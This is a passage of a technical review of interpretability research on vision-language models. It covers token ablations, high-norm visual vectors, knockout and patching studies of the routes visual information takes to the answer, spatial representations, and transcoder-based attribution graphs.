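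Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) support this result with a larger repeat of the experiment in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*. They asked InternVL3.5-8B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 to list the objects in photos, with 2,248 annotated targets. The smaller LLaVA named the target in 58% of cases. Removing the object's tokens, about 8% of all visual tokens, lowered this to 19%. Removing the same number of high-gradient tokens lowered it only to 44%, and removing as many random tokens lowered it to 57%. In InternVL3.5, removing the object's tokens lowered accuracy from 83% to 33%.

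The repeat also gives a rough idea of how much information leaves the object's patches. Schaumlöffel and colleagues chose photos in which the models no longer found the target after an image-editing network had painted it out. When only the object's tokens were removed, after the encoder had processed the object, LLaVA still gave about a third of its correct answers. Those answers probably depend on information that the encoder moved to other patches. Removing two more rings of tokens around the object lowered accuracy further, to 11%.

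Information is also redundant within the object. Removing only its inner tokens, about 3% of all visual tokens, lowered the smaller LLaVA's score by less than three percentage points.

The model needs an object's tokens to name it, but not their positions. Shuffling all the visual tokens raised the smaller LLaVA's naming accuracy from 58% to 62% but cut its score for drawing a box around the object from 35% to 2%. When the researchers copied object tokens into the surrounding area, the predicted box grew to include them. They also trained linear classifiers to read each token's grid position. The classifiers worked in the encoder's early layers, mostly failed in its last ones, and worked again inside the language model, where accuracy peaked around layer 12. The language model apparently reconstructs the layout from the order of the tokens.

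Neo and colleagues also applied the logit lens to visual tokens in photos with larger objects. They found that 24% of the tokens on an object decoded to its name in the best layer for each photo, which was about layer 26 of 33 on average. In the small Qwen2-VL-2B, 6.5% did. The test is strict because a token on a sweater that decodes to "diam", probably the start of "diamond" for the sweater's pattern, counts as a miss.

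Some background tokens decoded to number words that seemed to count the objects in the photo. Neo and colleagues ablated these tokens at the input, replacing them with tokens that contained nothing about the photo. The description didn't change, and the numbers still appeared at the same positions, so they must have come from other tokens through attention or from processing that doesn't depend on the image. The content decoded at a position therefore doesn't have to come from the patch there, and the model's answer doesn't have to depend on that patch.

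### Where the strongest text feature is active

Kravets and colleagues, whose VISTA method trains the projector to fit a text SAE, directly measured whether features are most active on the objects they name. For each of 380 COCO photos, they took the three features with the highest activations at each layer and noted the visual token where each one peaked. They then used a language model to keep only the features whose labels named an annotated object in the photo, which excluded labels as broad as "building structure and layout". Spatial localization accuracy is the share of the remaining features whose peak token lies inside the object's annotated box.

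A "zebra" feature that peaks on the fence outside the zebra's box counts as a miss, even if it is also active on every patch of the zebra.

| Encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |

With CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, four out of five object features peaked outside the object. The paper gives no chance level, but the probability that a random token falls inside an object's box is about equal to the box's share of the image area. If the boxes covered a fifth of the photo on average, CLIP's result would be no better than chance.

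Kravets and colleagues attribute the ranking to how the encoders were trained. CLIP is trained on whole images, which does little to keep a patch's content at that patch. DINOv2 learns to relate local views to the whole image, and they think this forces each patch to represent its own content. I-JEPA learns to predict the representations of hidden regions from visible ones. This requires information about the wider scene, which may spread features across neighboring patches.

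This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the training, and the encoder can't be the only cause. CLIP is frozen in all three models, so its output for a given photo is the same whether the score is 0.201 or 0.642. The difference must come from the projector or the language model. Kravets and colleagues suggest that larger language models help, but LLaMA-3.1-8B is almost as large as Gemma-2-9B and barely improves on the small Gemma.

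### The long vectors in the background

CLIP's unusually long background vectors may explain the misplaced peaks. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) followed these vectors into LLaVA-1.5's language model. Most of the encoder's vectors have a length below 60, but three to five per image exceed 100. Each of these long vectors received an average of 1.13% of the attention from the answer's tokens, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary visual token. Tokens that receive this much attention are called attention sinks. Still, an image has more than 570 ordinary tokens, and together they received almost 20 times as much attention as the long ones.

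To find out what the long vectors represent, Luo and colleagues averaged them for each image and trained linear classifiers on the averages. For comparison, they did the same with five random ordinary tokens. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy with CLIP.

| Task | Chance | Ordinary tokens | Long vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten kinds of object | 10% | 51% | 87% |
| Which of four brightness levels | 25% | 36% | 65% |
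| How many objects, from one to four | 25% | 45% | 56% |
| Which quarter of the image holds the object | 25% | 30% | 31% |

So the long vectors represent what the object is but barely represent where it is. The comparison doesn't show that the long vectors represent the object better than the object's own tokens do, because five random tokens often miss the object.

Luo and colleagues also found that the long vectors alone worked well for questions about simple images as a whole, but the model answered questions about details in complex images better without them. They then gave the long vectors a separate projector and selected which tokens to use for each question. This improved a model with about three billion parameters by up to 5.8 points on a group of benchmarks, but LLaVA-7B by only 0.2 points.

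The long vectors also change position when the photo shifts slightly. Ro and colleagues used their crops, shifted by one patch (14 pixels), to measure how far the summary vector's attention moved. In LLaVA-1.5's encoder, attention to long vectors moved by 5.2 patches on average, compared with 1.5 for attention to the other patches. If a feature peaks on a long vector, the same shift could move the peak to a different part of the background.

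Vector length can also raise the activations of local features. In the same encoder, the features that Ro and colleagues classified as local had an average activation of 89 on long vectors and 51 on ordinary ones. So a feature may peak in the background partly because the vector there is long.

This would fit Kravets and colleagues' finding that, with CLIP, about five tokens per image produce all the strongest text features. A similar number of tokens have long vectors, but nobody has checked whether they are the same ones. Vector length probably isn't the whole explanation, since larger versions of DINOv2 also produce long vectors.

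In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) dispute that such vectors summarize the image. They trained an SAE on the longest 2.4% of patch vectors at layer 8 of DINOv2-small. Gemma 3 labeled most of the features as textures or background. Removing the five most active features reduced the cosine similarity to the original representation by only 0.31%.

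The labels are weak evidence, because Gemma 3 labeled each feature using only the patches where it was most active. Long vectors tend to lie in the background, so these patches would show background even if the vectors represented the entire scene. Varma and colleagues report that a check using CLIP's representations agreed with the labels. The small effect of the ablation doesn't depend on the labels, but removing the top five features of an SAE trained on all of the model's tokens also had little effect, at 0.65%. Any model also has a longest 2.4% of vectors, whether or not they are outliers, and a small DINOv2 may lack the extreme outliers found in larger ones.

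### Tokens with a large effect on the encoder's output

Activation patching can test which encoder tokens matter without using features at all. In *Where To Look* (2026), Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh started with CLIP's similarity score for a photo and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". They added noise to the photo, which changes the score, and then restored one token at one layer from the run on the clean photo. The token's causal contribution is the fraction of the change that this reverses:

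contribution = (patched score − noisy score) / (clean score − noisy score)

They compared this with the overlap between the token's patch and the box around the target, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Across 100 examples, the correlation was only 0.062. One token had a contribution of 0.718 but an overlap of 0.049. Correlations were also close to zero in six larger VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5 (about 0.05). Kumar S and colleagues concluded that the tokens with the greatest effect often lie outside the target region.

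Their overlap measure exaggerates this. A patch that lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size has an overlap of 1/20, or 0.05, so the token with an overlap of 0.049 could be completely inside the target. Several other high-ranking tokens had no overlap, which is better evidence.

Restoring one token at a time can also hide the importance of an object's patches. If a hundred patches on a zebra carry similar information, restoring any one of them may barely change the score, even if together they determine it. A single long vector that summarizes the image could have a much larger effect. The object's patches could therefore still be important as a group, despite the low correlation.

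### What a heat map can show

The same difference between one token and a group can reconcile CLIP's low localization scores with the ablation results. Suppose each of 100 tokens on a zebra has a "zebra" activation of 2, and one high-norm token on the fence has an activation of 8. Spatial localization accuracy counts this as a miss because it is based only on the strongest activation, which is on the fence.

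Suppose that each token contributes its activation multiplied by the attention it receives, using the average percentages for LLaVA-1.5. The zebra's tokens contribute 100 × 2 × 0.15 = 30, and the long-vector token on the fence contributes 8 × 1.13, or about 9. Removing the zebra's tokens would therefore delete more than three-quarters of the total, far more than removing the long-vector token would.

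The example's activations are invented, and real attention varies between layers and questions, but the pattern matches the experiments. LLaVA-1.5 lost at most 5% of its correct answers when the longest visual tokens were removed in Neo's tests, and removing them in Schaumlöffel's tests slightly improved the smaller LLaVA's naming accuracy. Both groups selected tokens by their length after the projector, whereas Luo and colleagues measured length in the encoder, so the three groups may not have examined exactly the same tokens. The localization scores also come from other VLMs, whose language models were frozen. Measuring localization and ablating tokens in the same model would be a better test of this explanation.

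A heat map shows how strongly a feature is active in the vector at each position, but not which part of the photo caused the activation. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations in a CLIP encoder back to the input patches. A feature they named "Despair" peaked on an empty patch of floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the photo caused the activation. The feature was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Someone who labeled it from its peak would probably have called it "floor".

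To check their method, Han and colleagues began with a blank image and added patches from the photo in order of importance. The patches their tracing ranked highest restored a feature's activation better than the patches where the feature was most active. They also inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand. Features that peaked away from their evidence were rare before layer 9 but made up about 14% at layer 22. So even late in the encoder, the heat map's peak was roughly in the right place for most of the inspected features, though judging this by eye is subjective.

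A heat map also can't show whether the language model uses the feature at the highlighted position. The feature can peak on the fence without the model mistaking the fence for a zebra, or on the zebra without the answer depending on that token. Dividing each activation by the length of its vector would make a heat map easier to interpret, because it would separate patches where "zebra" makes up much of the vector from those where the vector is just long.

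## By what route does visual information reach the answer?

A feature at a visual token can affect the answer only if its information reaches the final token, the last position in the prompt, where the model produces the first word of its answer. Attention can carry it there in two ways. In the direct pathway, the final token attends to the visual tokens. In the text-mediated pathway, the question's tokens first attend to the visual tokens, and the final token then attends to the question's tokens. The pathway a model uses determines how late in the network a feature at a visual token can still affect the answer.

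### Blocking a route and swapping its contents

Attention knockout blocks a route. In each layer, position i gives every earlier position j a weight that depends on a learned score sᵢⱼ:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ + Mᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ + Mᵢₖ)

The mask M is normally 0 for earlier positions and −∞ for later ones, which keeps a token from attending to what follows it. To knock out a route, researchers also set Mᵢⱼ to −∞ for every pair of positions on that route. The attention weights for those pairs become zero, and the remaining weights grow proportionally so that they still sum to 1. If the final token gives 20% of its attention to the image, 30% to the question and 50% to everything else, blocking the image raises the other two shares to 37.5% and 62.5%.

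Activation patching leaves the routes open and changes what they carry. It needs two runs with the same question but different images, an original and a counterfactual, that lead to different answers. At layer l, the researcher replaces the vectors at a chosen set of positions:

h′ₗ(k) = h̃ₗ(k) if position k is in the chosen set, otherwise hₗ(k)

Here hₗ(k) is the vector at position k in the original run and h̃ₗ(k) is the vector at the same position in the counterfactual run. The remaining layers then run as usual. The restoration score measures how far the model moves toward the counterfactual answer:

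restoration score = (P_patched − P_original) / (P_counterfactual − P_original)

All three terms are probabilities of the counterfactual answer. Suppose the original photo shows a zebra and the counterfactual photo shows a horse. The model gives "horse" a probability of 0.02 on the zebra photo, 0.90 on the horse photo, and 0.70 on the zebra photo with patched vectors. The score is (0.70 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.77, so the patched vectors produce 77% of the change that the horse photo produces.

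### Conflicting results from knockout

The early studies used knockout and reached different conclusions about closely related models. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested four LLaVA models on six types of question from GQA. They used only questions the model had answered correctly and blocked attention in about nine neighboring layers at a time.

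In LLaVA-1.5-13B, preventing the final token from attending to the question lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to about 30% for one question type. Preventing it from attending to the image made little difference, except for a slight effect on questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?". Preventing the question tokens from attending to the image lowered the probability by about 60% on average in the first few layers. Doing so around layer 10 caused a second, smaller drop of about 21% in four of the six question types.

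The first drop came mainly from patches outside the objects mentioned in the question, and the second mainly from patches showing those objects. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the question's tokens first receive general information about the whole image, then receive details of the relevant objects, and finally pass both to the final token. However, each test let the final token attend to the image in all the other layers, so the tests could have missed a direct route that spans many layers.

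In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) blocked routes in all layers at once. They asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photos and had a judge model compare the objects in each description with those in InternVL2's normal description. They scored the match with F1, which falls when objects go missing or new ones appear. Because the judge was inconsistent, even descriptions that the intervention barely affected scored only about 0.8.

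When the words of the description couldn't attend to the image, the score was 0.4. The model could still say that a black cat was sitting in a sink, but left out the faucet and the toothpaste. When the tokens of the instruction, "describe the image", couldn't attend to the image, the score was 0, even though the words of the description still could. Restoring access only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network, brought the score back to 0.75–0.81.

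Kaduri and colleagues therefore found evidence for both routes. The instruction's tokens carry an outline of the scene, and details reach the description's words directly from the visual tokens in the middle layers. In those layers, attention from the word for an object peaked on or right next to the object in almost 73% of cases. The score of 0 is harder to interpret, because the model apologized that it couldn't see images, or repeated "I'm sorry", instead of describing a vague or wrong scene. The instruction's tokens may need access to the image for the model to detect that there is one, in addition to any details they carry.

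Neo and colleagues, whose token ablations showed that object information stays near the object, argued that the final token takes this information directly from the object's tokens. They tested this in LLaVA-1.5 on the 100 photos with open questions used in those ablations. Blocking the final token from the object's tokens and their neighbors in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of its normal level, and blocking it in all layers reduced performance to 67%. So the final token takes some information by this route, but the model still gave most of its correct answers when the route was blocked.

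### The normal route depends on the task

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) uses patching instead of knockout as its main method. It compares three tasks in Qwen3-VL-4B: recognition (what an object is), spatial relations (where one object is relative to another), and localization (where an object is in the image). Each task has 400 synthetic images of colored shapes and a set of natural photos. For the photos in the spatial relations and localization tasks, the counterfactual is a mirror image, so "left" becomes "right".

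Salazar and colleagues first replaced the vectors at the question's tokens in every layer with those from the counterfactual run, but not the vectors at the visual tokens. The question's tokens then carried information about one image and the visual tokens about another, so the researchers could tell from the answer which set of tokens the model relied on.

For spatial relations, the answer followed the question's tokens in 98% of synthetic cases and 91% of photos. For recognition, it did so in 0% and 3%, respectively. For localization, it did so in 0% of synthetic cases and 90% of photos. Salazar and colleagues suggest that because a photo usually contains several objects, the model may have to pick out the right one before locating it. This step isn't needed for a synthetic image of a single shape on a white background.

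Patching one layer at a time showed at which layers the information moves. For spatial relations, the answer depended on the visual tokens only in the early layers, on the question's tokens in the middle layers, and on the final token after that. For recognition, changing the visual tokens affected the answer until late in the network, and changing the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. But the natural recognition test had only 61 pairs, and most of its questions were "What is the person holding?"

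The prompt can change the route too. When the prompt listed the possible answers ("Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle"), patching the question's tokens began to change the model's answers in the recognition task. Accuracy hardly changed, so the list didn't make the task noticeably easier or harder. Rewording the question without listing the answers didn't change the route in any task.

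A plausible explanation is that each listed word can absorb the visual information relevant to it. A video study by Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), *From Vision to Language*, supports this. They gave Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision short videos, each with two Italian descriptions, one correct and one with a small error, such as a girl walking on a path instead of a carpet. They used 1,600 pairs each for spatial, causal and temporal differences. They then blocked attention to the video from one part of the prompt at a time, in all layers, and checked which description the model assigned the higher probability.

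The table shows that removing the video lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 67% to 54% on spatial pairs and from 81% to 62% on causal pairs.

| Text blocked from the video | Spatial: change in points | Causal: change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction ("Choose the correct description") | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Option A | −5.0 | −7.9 |
| Option B | −2.6 | −4.9 |
| Instruction and both options | −11.8 | −15.5 |
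| Response | −0.4 | +0.3 |

Blocking the instruction and both options removed almost all the benefit of the video, even though the response could still attend to the video directly. LLaVA-OneVision showed the same pattern. Within the options, blocking nouns had one of the largest effects. However, the scoring method may favor this route, because Testa and colleagues measured the probability of the full description as a response. That sentence had already appeared as an option, so the model could largely copy it.

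The temporal pairs are less informative about the route. With this scoring, both models did worse than chance even with the full video (43% and 44%), and the wording seems partly responsible. When the difference between the descriptions depended on the word "while", Qwen2.5-VL chose the correct one only 13% of the time with the video and 12% without it.

These results can explain much of the disagreement between the knockout studies. Three of the six question types that Zhang and colleagues used name the possible answers, as in "wood or metal?", and one of those three also asks about a spatial relation. Both properties favor the text-mediated pathway. Neo and colleagues asked open questions about what an object was, and such questions favor the direct pathway.

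### What the model uses and what it can do without

Salazar and colleagues next tested whether the route that a model normally ignores could still supply the answer. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B an image of random noise. In every layer, they replaced the vectors at the question's tokens with those from a run on the real image, so only these tokens held useful visual information. In a separate experiment, they used knockout to block each route in all layers.

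The table compares the results with the normal route according to patching. The last three columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task and images | Normal route | Accuracy with noise image (%) | Image to final token blocked | Image to question blocked | Question to final token blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | Direct | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, photos | Direct | 81.9 | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
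| Relations, synthetic | Text-mediated | 100.0 | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations, photos | Text-mediated | 94.9 | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization, synthetic | Direct | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization, photos | Text-mediated | 95.8 | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

The question's tokens thus contain enough information to identify an object, even though patching them has no effect in a normal recognition task. Cutting off the final token's access to the image barely affects recognition either. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the text-mediated pathway serves as a fallback when the direct one isn't available. The direct pathway is a weaker substitute for the text-mediated one, because cutting off the question's access to the image lowers scores on spatial relations in photos by 35 points.

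Accuracy here is a lenient measure because it only requires the correct answer to score higher than the other valid answers. In the noise test for synthetic localization, the model's highest-scoring word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, and the restoration score was only 0.08. Accuracy was still 100% because the correct direction always scored higher than the other three.

Visual information could also reach the answer through the formatting markers between the question and the model's reply. These markers can attend to the image, and the final token can attend to them. Salazar and colleagues never blocked or patched the markers, and they mention them as a possible reason why blocking the final token from the question had so little effect. The markers could also carry information in the recognition task. The patching results therefore show that the question's words don't supply the object's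 identity, but they don't show that the final token reads it directly from the visual tokens.

The patching results held in larger models. In Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, the answer never followed the question's tokens in recognition but did so in 80–100% of spatial relations cases. InternVL3.5-4B had the same pattern with somewhat lower restoration scores. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed only in that it also used the text-mediated pathway for localization in synthetic images.

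Knockout gave a more surprising result in LLaVA-1.5. When the question's tokens couldn't attend to the image, recognition of synthetic shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, exactly the model's score with no image. Yet patching indicated that LLaVA-1.5, like the other models, takes an object's identity from the visual tokens. The question's tokens may need the image for some other purpose, such as preparing the final token to look for a shape. Or question tokens without visual information may be so unlike anything in training that they disrupt the rest of the computation. Either could also explain the apologies from InternVL2-76B.

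Knockout can therefore make an important route look unimportant because another route takes over, or make a route seem to carry information when blocking it damages the model in some other way. It does show whether the model can still answer without the route. Patching keeps every route open, so its results are closer to what the model normally does.

Patching has its own bias because it sets the two sources against each other. Suppose the visual tokens add 5 to the score for "zebra" through the direct pathway and the question's tokens add 2. If knockout blocks the direct pathway, "zebra" still outscores "horse" by 2 to 0, and the model answers correctly. If patching makes the question's tokens add their 2 to "horse" instead, "zebra" outscores "horse" by 5 to 2, and the probability of "horse" is only about 5%. The restoration score would be close to zero, although the question's tokens supply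 more than a quarter of the evidence in a normal run. A source with a low score is weaker than the other source but may still contribute to the answer.

This distinction changes the interpretation of an earlier result from LLaVA-NeXT, where setting all the visual tokens to zero after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of captions. That experiment was an ablation, so it doesn't show that the model normally stops using the visual tokens after that layer, or that they no longer contain the information. The question's tokens may hold a copy that the model can use when the visual tokens are removed. The descriptions from InternVL2-76B also suggest that such a copy can lack detail. Replacing the visual tokens after layer 12 with those from another photo would be a better test. If details from the second photo appeared in the caption, the model would still be using the visual tokens after layer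 12.

### Measuring the shift from image to text

Instead of intervening, one can estimate how well the visual tokens and the question's tokens predict the answer at each layer. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, did this with partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts:

I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

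V is the average visual token at a layer, L is the average question token, and Y is the answer. R is the redundant information about Y, which either source provides alone. U_V is the information available only from the visual tokens, and U_L is the information available only from the question's tokens. S, the synergy, is available only when both are known. For example, if the answer is "yes" exactly when two coin flips match, knowing one flip doesn't help predict the answer, but the two together determine it, so all the information is synergy.

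Such quantities are very hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of dimensions. Wu and colleagues therefore reduced the number of dimensions and trained a reversible network to give the data a Gaussian distribution, so that they could calculate the quantities with existing formulas. They applied the method to LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on six types of GQA question.

In both models, the information unique to the visual tokens peaked in the early layers and then declined. The information unique to the question's tokens rose sharply in the late layers and ended at about 82% of the total, compared with about 6% for the visual tokens. Synergy ended below 2%. The two models' curves had almost the same shape, with correlations above 0.96. When the researchers blocked the question from the image, more information remained unique to the visual tokens, as one would expect if visual information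 normally passes through the question's tokens.

By the late layers, the question's tokens contain information from the image, but the method counts anything found only at those positions as language. The 82% therefore doesn't mean that the model mostly guesses from the wording of the question. Part of the rise also follows from the order of the prompt. The question comes after the image, so only the question's tokens can combine the two and represent the answer.

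Averaging may also hide much of the visual information. An object that covers 12 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens contributes only about 2% of the average. Wu and colleagues report similar trends with other ways of summarizing the tokens, but the low synergy remains puzzling. Before the image and the question have mixed, answering should usually require both, so synergy should be high in the early layers. The decomposition is consistent with a gradual transfer to the text, but it measures what the summaries can predict, not which tokens the final token gets information from.

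### How models answer questions about position

Spatial relations were the clearest case of the text-mediated pathway, and two studies examined what the tokens carry when a model answers questions about them. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran models on a photo and its mirror image and swapped vectors between the runs, one layer at a time. Swapping the vectors of the visual tokens reversed the answer in early layers, and swapping those of all the text tokens reversed it in later ones. Swapping only the vectors of the object words, such as "dog" in "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", had an effect only in a narrow band of middle layers, which suggests that the "dog" token carries the dog's position there.

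To isolate the position, Kang and colleagues placed rendered objects at each of 16 positions in a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the vector for the object's name in the question. They then calculated what they call a spatial ID for each position (i, j):

spatial ID(i, j) = average over objects of [vector with the object at (i, j) − average vector over all 16 positions]

Subtracting the average removes the part of the vector for the word "dog" that stays the same wherever the dog is, and averaging over objects removes what is specific to dogs. In many models, the resulting vectors form an approximate grid when projected onto a horizontal and a vertical direction. Kang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each visual token is the sum of a content part and a position part. When attention copies the dog's visual token to the word "dog", it copies the position part too.

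The researchers then changed the spatial IDs at the object words to favor the opposite answer. Across 11 VLMs, this reversed the model's preference in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The models therefore use the spatial IDs, but the interventions were strong enough that random vectors also reversed some preferences. In LLaVA-1.5, moving an object's ID up or down also changed answers about whether it was in front of or behind something, so this model doesn't represent depth separately from height.

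Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, asked where the position information comes from. Their main experiments used Qwen2-VL-7B and images of three colored squares in a row or column. A typical task was to name the color of the square to the left of the green one.

They first patched in the final token from a run with different colors and a different direction in the question. Suppose the original answer is red, the color of the first square, and the other run's answer is black, the color of the third square in its image. The third square in the original image is blue. Patching up to layer 19 left the answer as red. Patching in layers 20 to 22 changed it to blue, and patching from layer 23 on changed it to black. The final token therefore represents "the third square" for a few layers before it represents a color.

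Linear classifiers could identify each square's place in the row from the visual tokens with almost perfect accuracy as soon as the tokens left the projector. They could also do so from the background strips above and below each square. To test whether the model uses this information, Cui and colleagues swapped the left and right positions while keeping the colors the same. Patching only the squares' tokens didn't reliably change the answer, but patching the squares together with their background strips did, at every depth up to layer 24.

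The language model can also compute the order itself. To remove the encoder's position information, Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those from an image of a single centered square, and the background tokens with those from an empty image. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance. Patching only the squares' tokens in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer, which suggests that the language model had added position information there as a backup.

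This seems to conflict with the finding that, in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, a token's grid position was mostly unreadable in the encoder's last layers. But the models, encoders and tests all differ. Distinguishing left, middle and right is much easier than identifying one position in a full grid, so an encoder could pass on a coarse layout after losing the exact coordinates.

To test whether the result extends to photos, Cui and colleagues added the classifiers' directions to all visual tokens, which amplifies position information without specifying the correct answer. Accuracy on spatial questions rose from 60% to 82% in Qwen2-VL-2B and from 53% to 72% in Gemma 3 4B. Random directions raised it only to 65% and 57%. The researchers chose the strength for each photo, which inflates both results, but the gains persisted when they chose it on separate validation data.

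The two studies disagree about which tokens matter most, with Kang and colleagues emphasizing the object words and Cui and colleagues the visual tokens. Salazar and colleagues attribute this to differences in the studies' questions. "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" asks for a relation, whereas the question about the squares uses a relation to pick out an object and then asks for its color. Naming the color is a form of recognition, for which models tend to use the direct pathway. A model may well use both routes to answer a single question, with the text helping to determine which square is meant and the visual tokens supplying its color.

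## How can a computation be traced from image patch to word?

Patching can show that the answer "zebra" depends on the visual tokens up to some layer and on the last position after that, but it doesn't show what the model computes along the way. SAEs don't show this either, because each one only describes vectors at one point in the network. An SAE at layer 5 might have a "stripes" feature that is active on the zebra's flank, and an SAE at layer 20 might have a "zebra" feature that is active at the last position. This doesn't establish that the model recognized the animal by its stripes, since the "zebra" feature may depend on the animal's outline instead. To link features, researchers have turned to transcoders, which imitate the computation of an MLP layer.

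### From SAEs to transcoders

Switching off "stripes" and checking whether "zebra" weakens would show whether the first feature contributes to the second in one photo. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why SAEs can't show this in general. An SAE feature usually involves many MLP neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its effect on a feature after the MLP depends on everything else in the MLP's input. In the paper's example, a test on one input might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but English surnames might activate that later feature too, and Polish surnames might not activate it on other inputs.

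A transcoder has the same two layers as an SAE but a different training target. It takes the MLP's input x, and its own output TC(x) has to predict the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + L1 penalty

Each feature has two directions. Its encoder direction, a row of the encoder matrix, determines which inputs activate it, and its decoder direction, a column of the decoder matrix, is what it adds to the residual stream. For features s and t at the same position, with s in an earlier layer, the direct contribution of s to t is:

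contribution = activation of s × (decoder direction of s · encoder direction of t)

The activation depends on the input, but the dot product is fixed once training ends, so researchers can list the earlier features that could activate t without running any examples. Dunefsky and colleagues identified a feature in GPT-2 by comparing its encoder direction with the starting vectors of all word pieces. The best matches were surname endings such as "owsky" and "kowski". This comparison isn't possible for image features because visual tokens have no fixed table of starting vectors.

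Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 of each from a small language model without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph combines these contributions into a map of how a model produced a particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) developed the method for language models in *Circuit Tracing*.

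Researchers start by replacing every MLP with transcoder features. The replacement is imperfect, so at each layer and position they add back the error, the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's. With these corrections, the rebuilt model gives exactly the same output as the original on the chosen prompt.

Two other parts of the model would still make the effects of features hard to add up. Attention weights depend on the vectors themselves, and normalization divides each vector by a measure of its size. Ameisen and colleagues record both during a normal run and then treat them as constants. Doubling a feature's activation now doubles its direct effect on everything later. The graph has a node for each token's starting vector, each active feature, each error and each likely output word, and the edge from node s to node t is:

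edge(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

w(s → t) = dₛᵀ J eₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ is its decoder direction and eₜ is the encoder direction of t. The matrix J describes how a vector changes as it passes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The virtual weight w extends the earlier dot product to features at different positions. Apart from a constant offset, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the ReLU.

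This example uses invented numbers and three nodes: a "stripes" feature at a patch on the zebra's flank, a "zebra" feature at the last position, and the output word "zebra". The "stripes" feature has an activation of 3 and a decoder direction of (2, 1). The "zebra" feature has an encoder direction of (3, −1), so the dot product is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Suppose 40% of the attention from the last position goes to the patch, normalization halves the incoming vector, and attention makes no other changes to it. The virtual weight is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 1, and the edge between the two features is 3 × 1 = 3. If nothing else feeds into the "zebra" feature, its activation is also 3.

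If the virtual weight from the "zebra" feature to the output word is 2, that edge is 3 × 2 = 6. The "stripes" feature may also affect the word directly, with a virtual weight of 0.5 and an edge of 1.5. The word's score is then 7.5, of which 80% comes through the "zebra" feature.

Suppose the "zebra" feature's activation is 4, but the contributions traced so far add up to only 3. The missing 1 might come from an error node. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the trace stops there.

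A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They convert the edges into each node to shares that add up to 1, ignoring signs, and multiply the shares along every path to the output. If A is the matrix of shares, the total influence over paths of all lengths is:

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the three-node example, the "zebra" feature has an influence of 0.8 on the word. The "stripes" feature has an influence of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 = 1, because everything in this small graph starts from it. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically makes a graph ten times smaller, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the model's behavior.

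### Graphs for images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to Gemma-3-4B, a VLM that passes 256 visual tokens per image through 34 layers. Unlike LLaVA, Gemma 3 lets visual tokens attend to later visual tokens as well as earlier ones. The researchers trained one transcoder per layer on 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned ImageNet photos and 72,000 images with questions and answers. Each transcoder has about 164,000 features, of which at most 48 are active for any token. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 processors.

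Images make the graphs very large. With 48 features per token and layer, a single image can activate about 418,000 features before the model processes any text. Yang and colleagues include at most 7,500 of these in a graph, chosen by estimated influence, and pruning usually leaves fewer than 2,000. Computing one graph takes 20 minutes on an H100, and collecting the examples needed to label about 1,000 features takes 20 hours of processor time.

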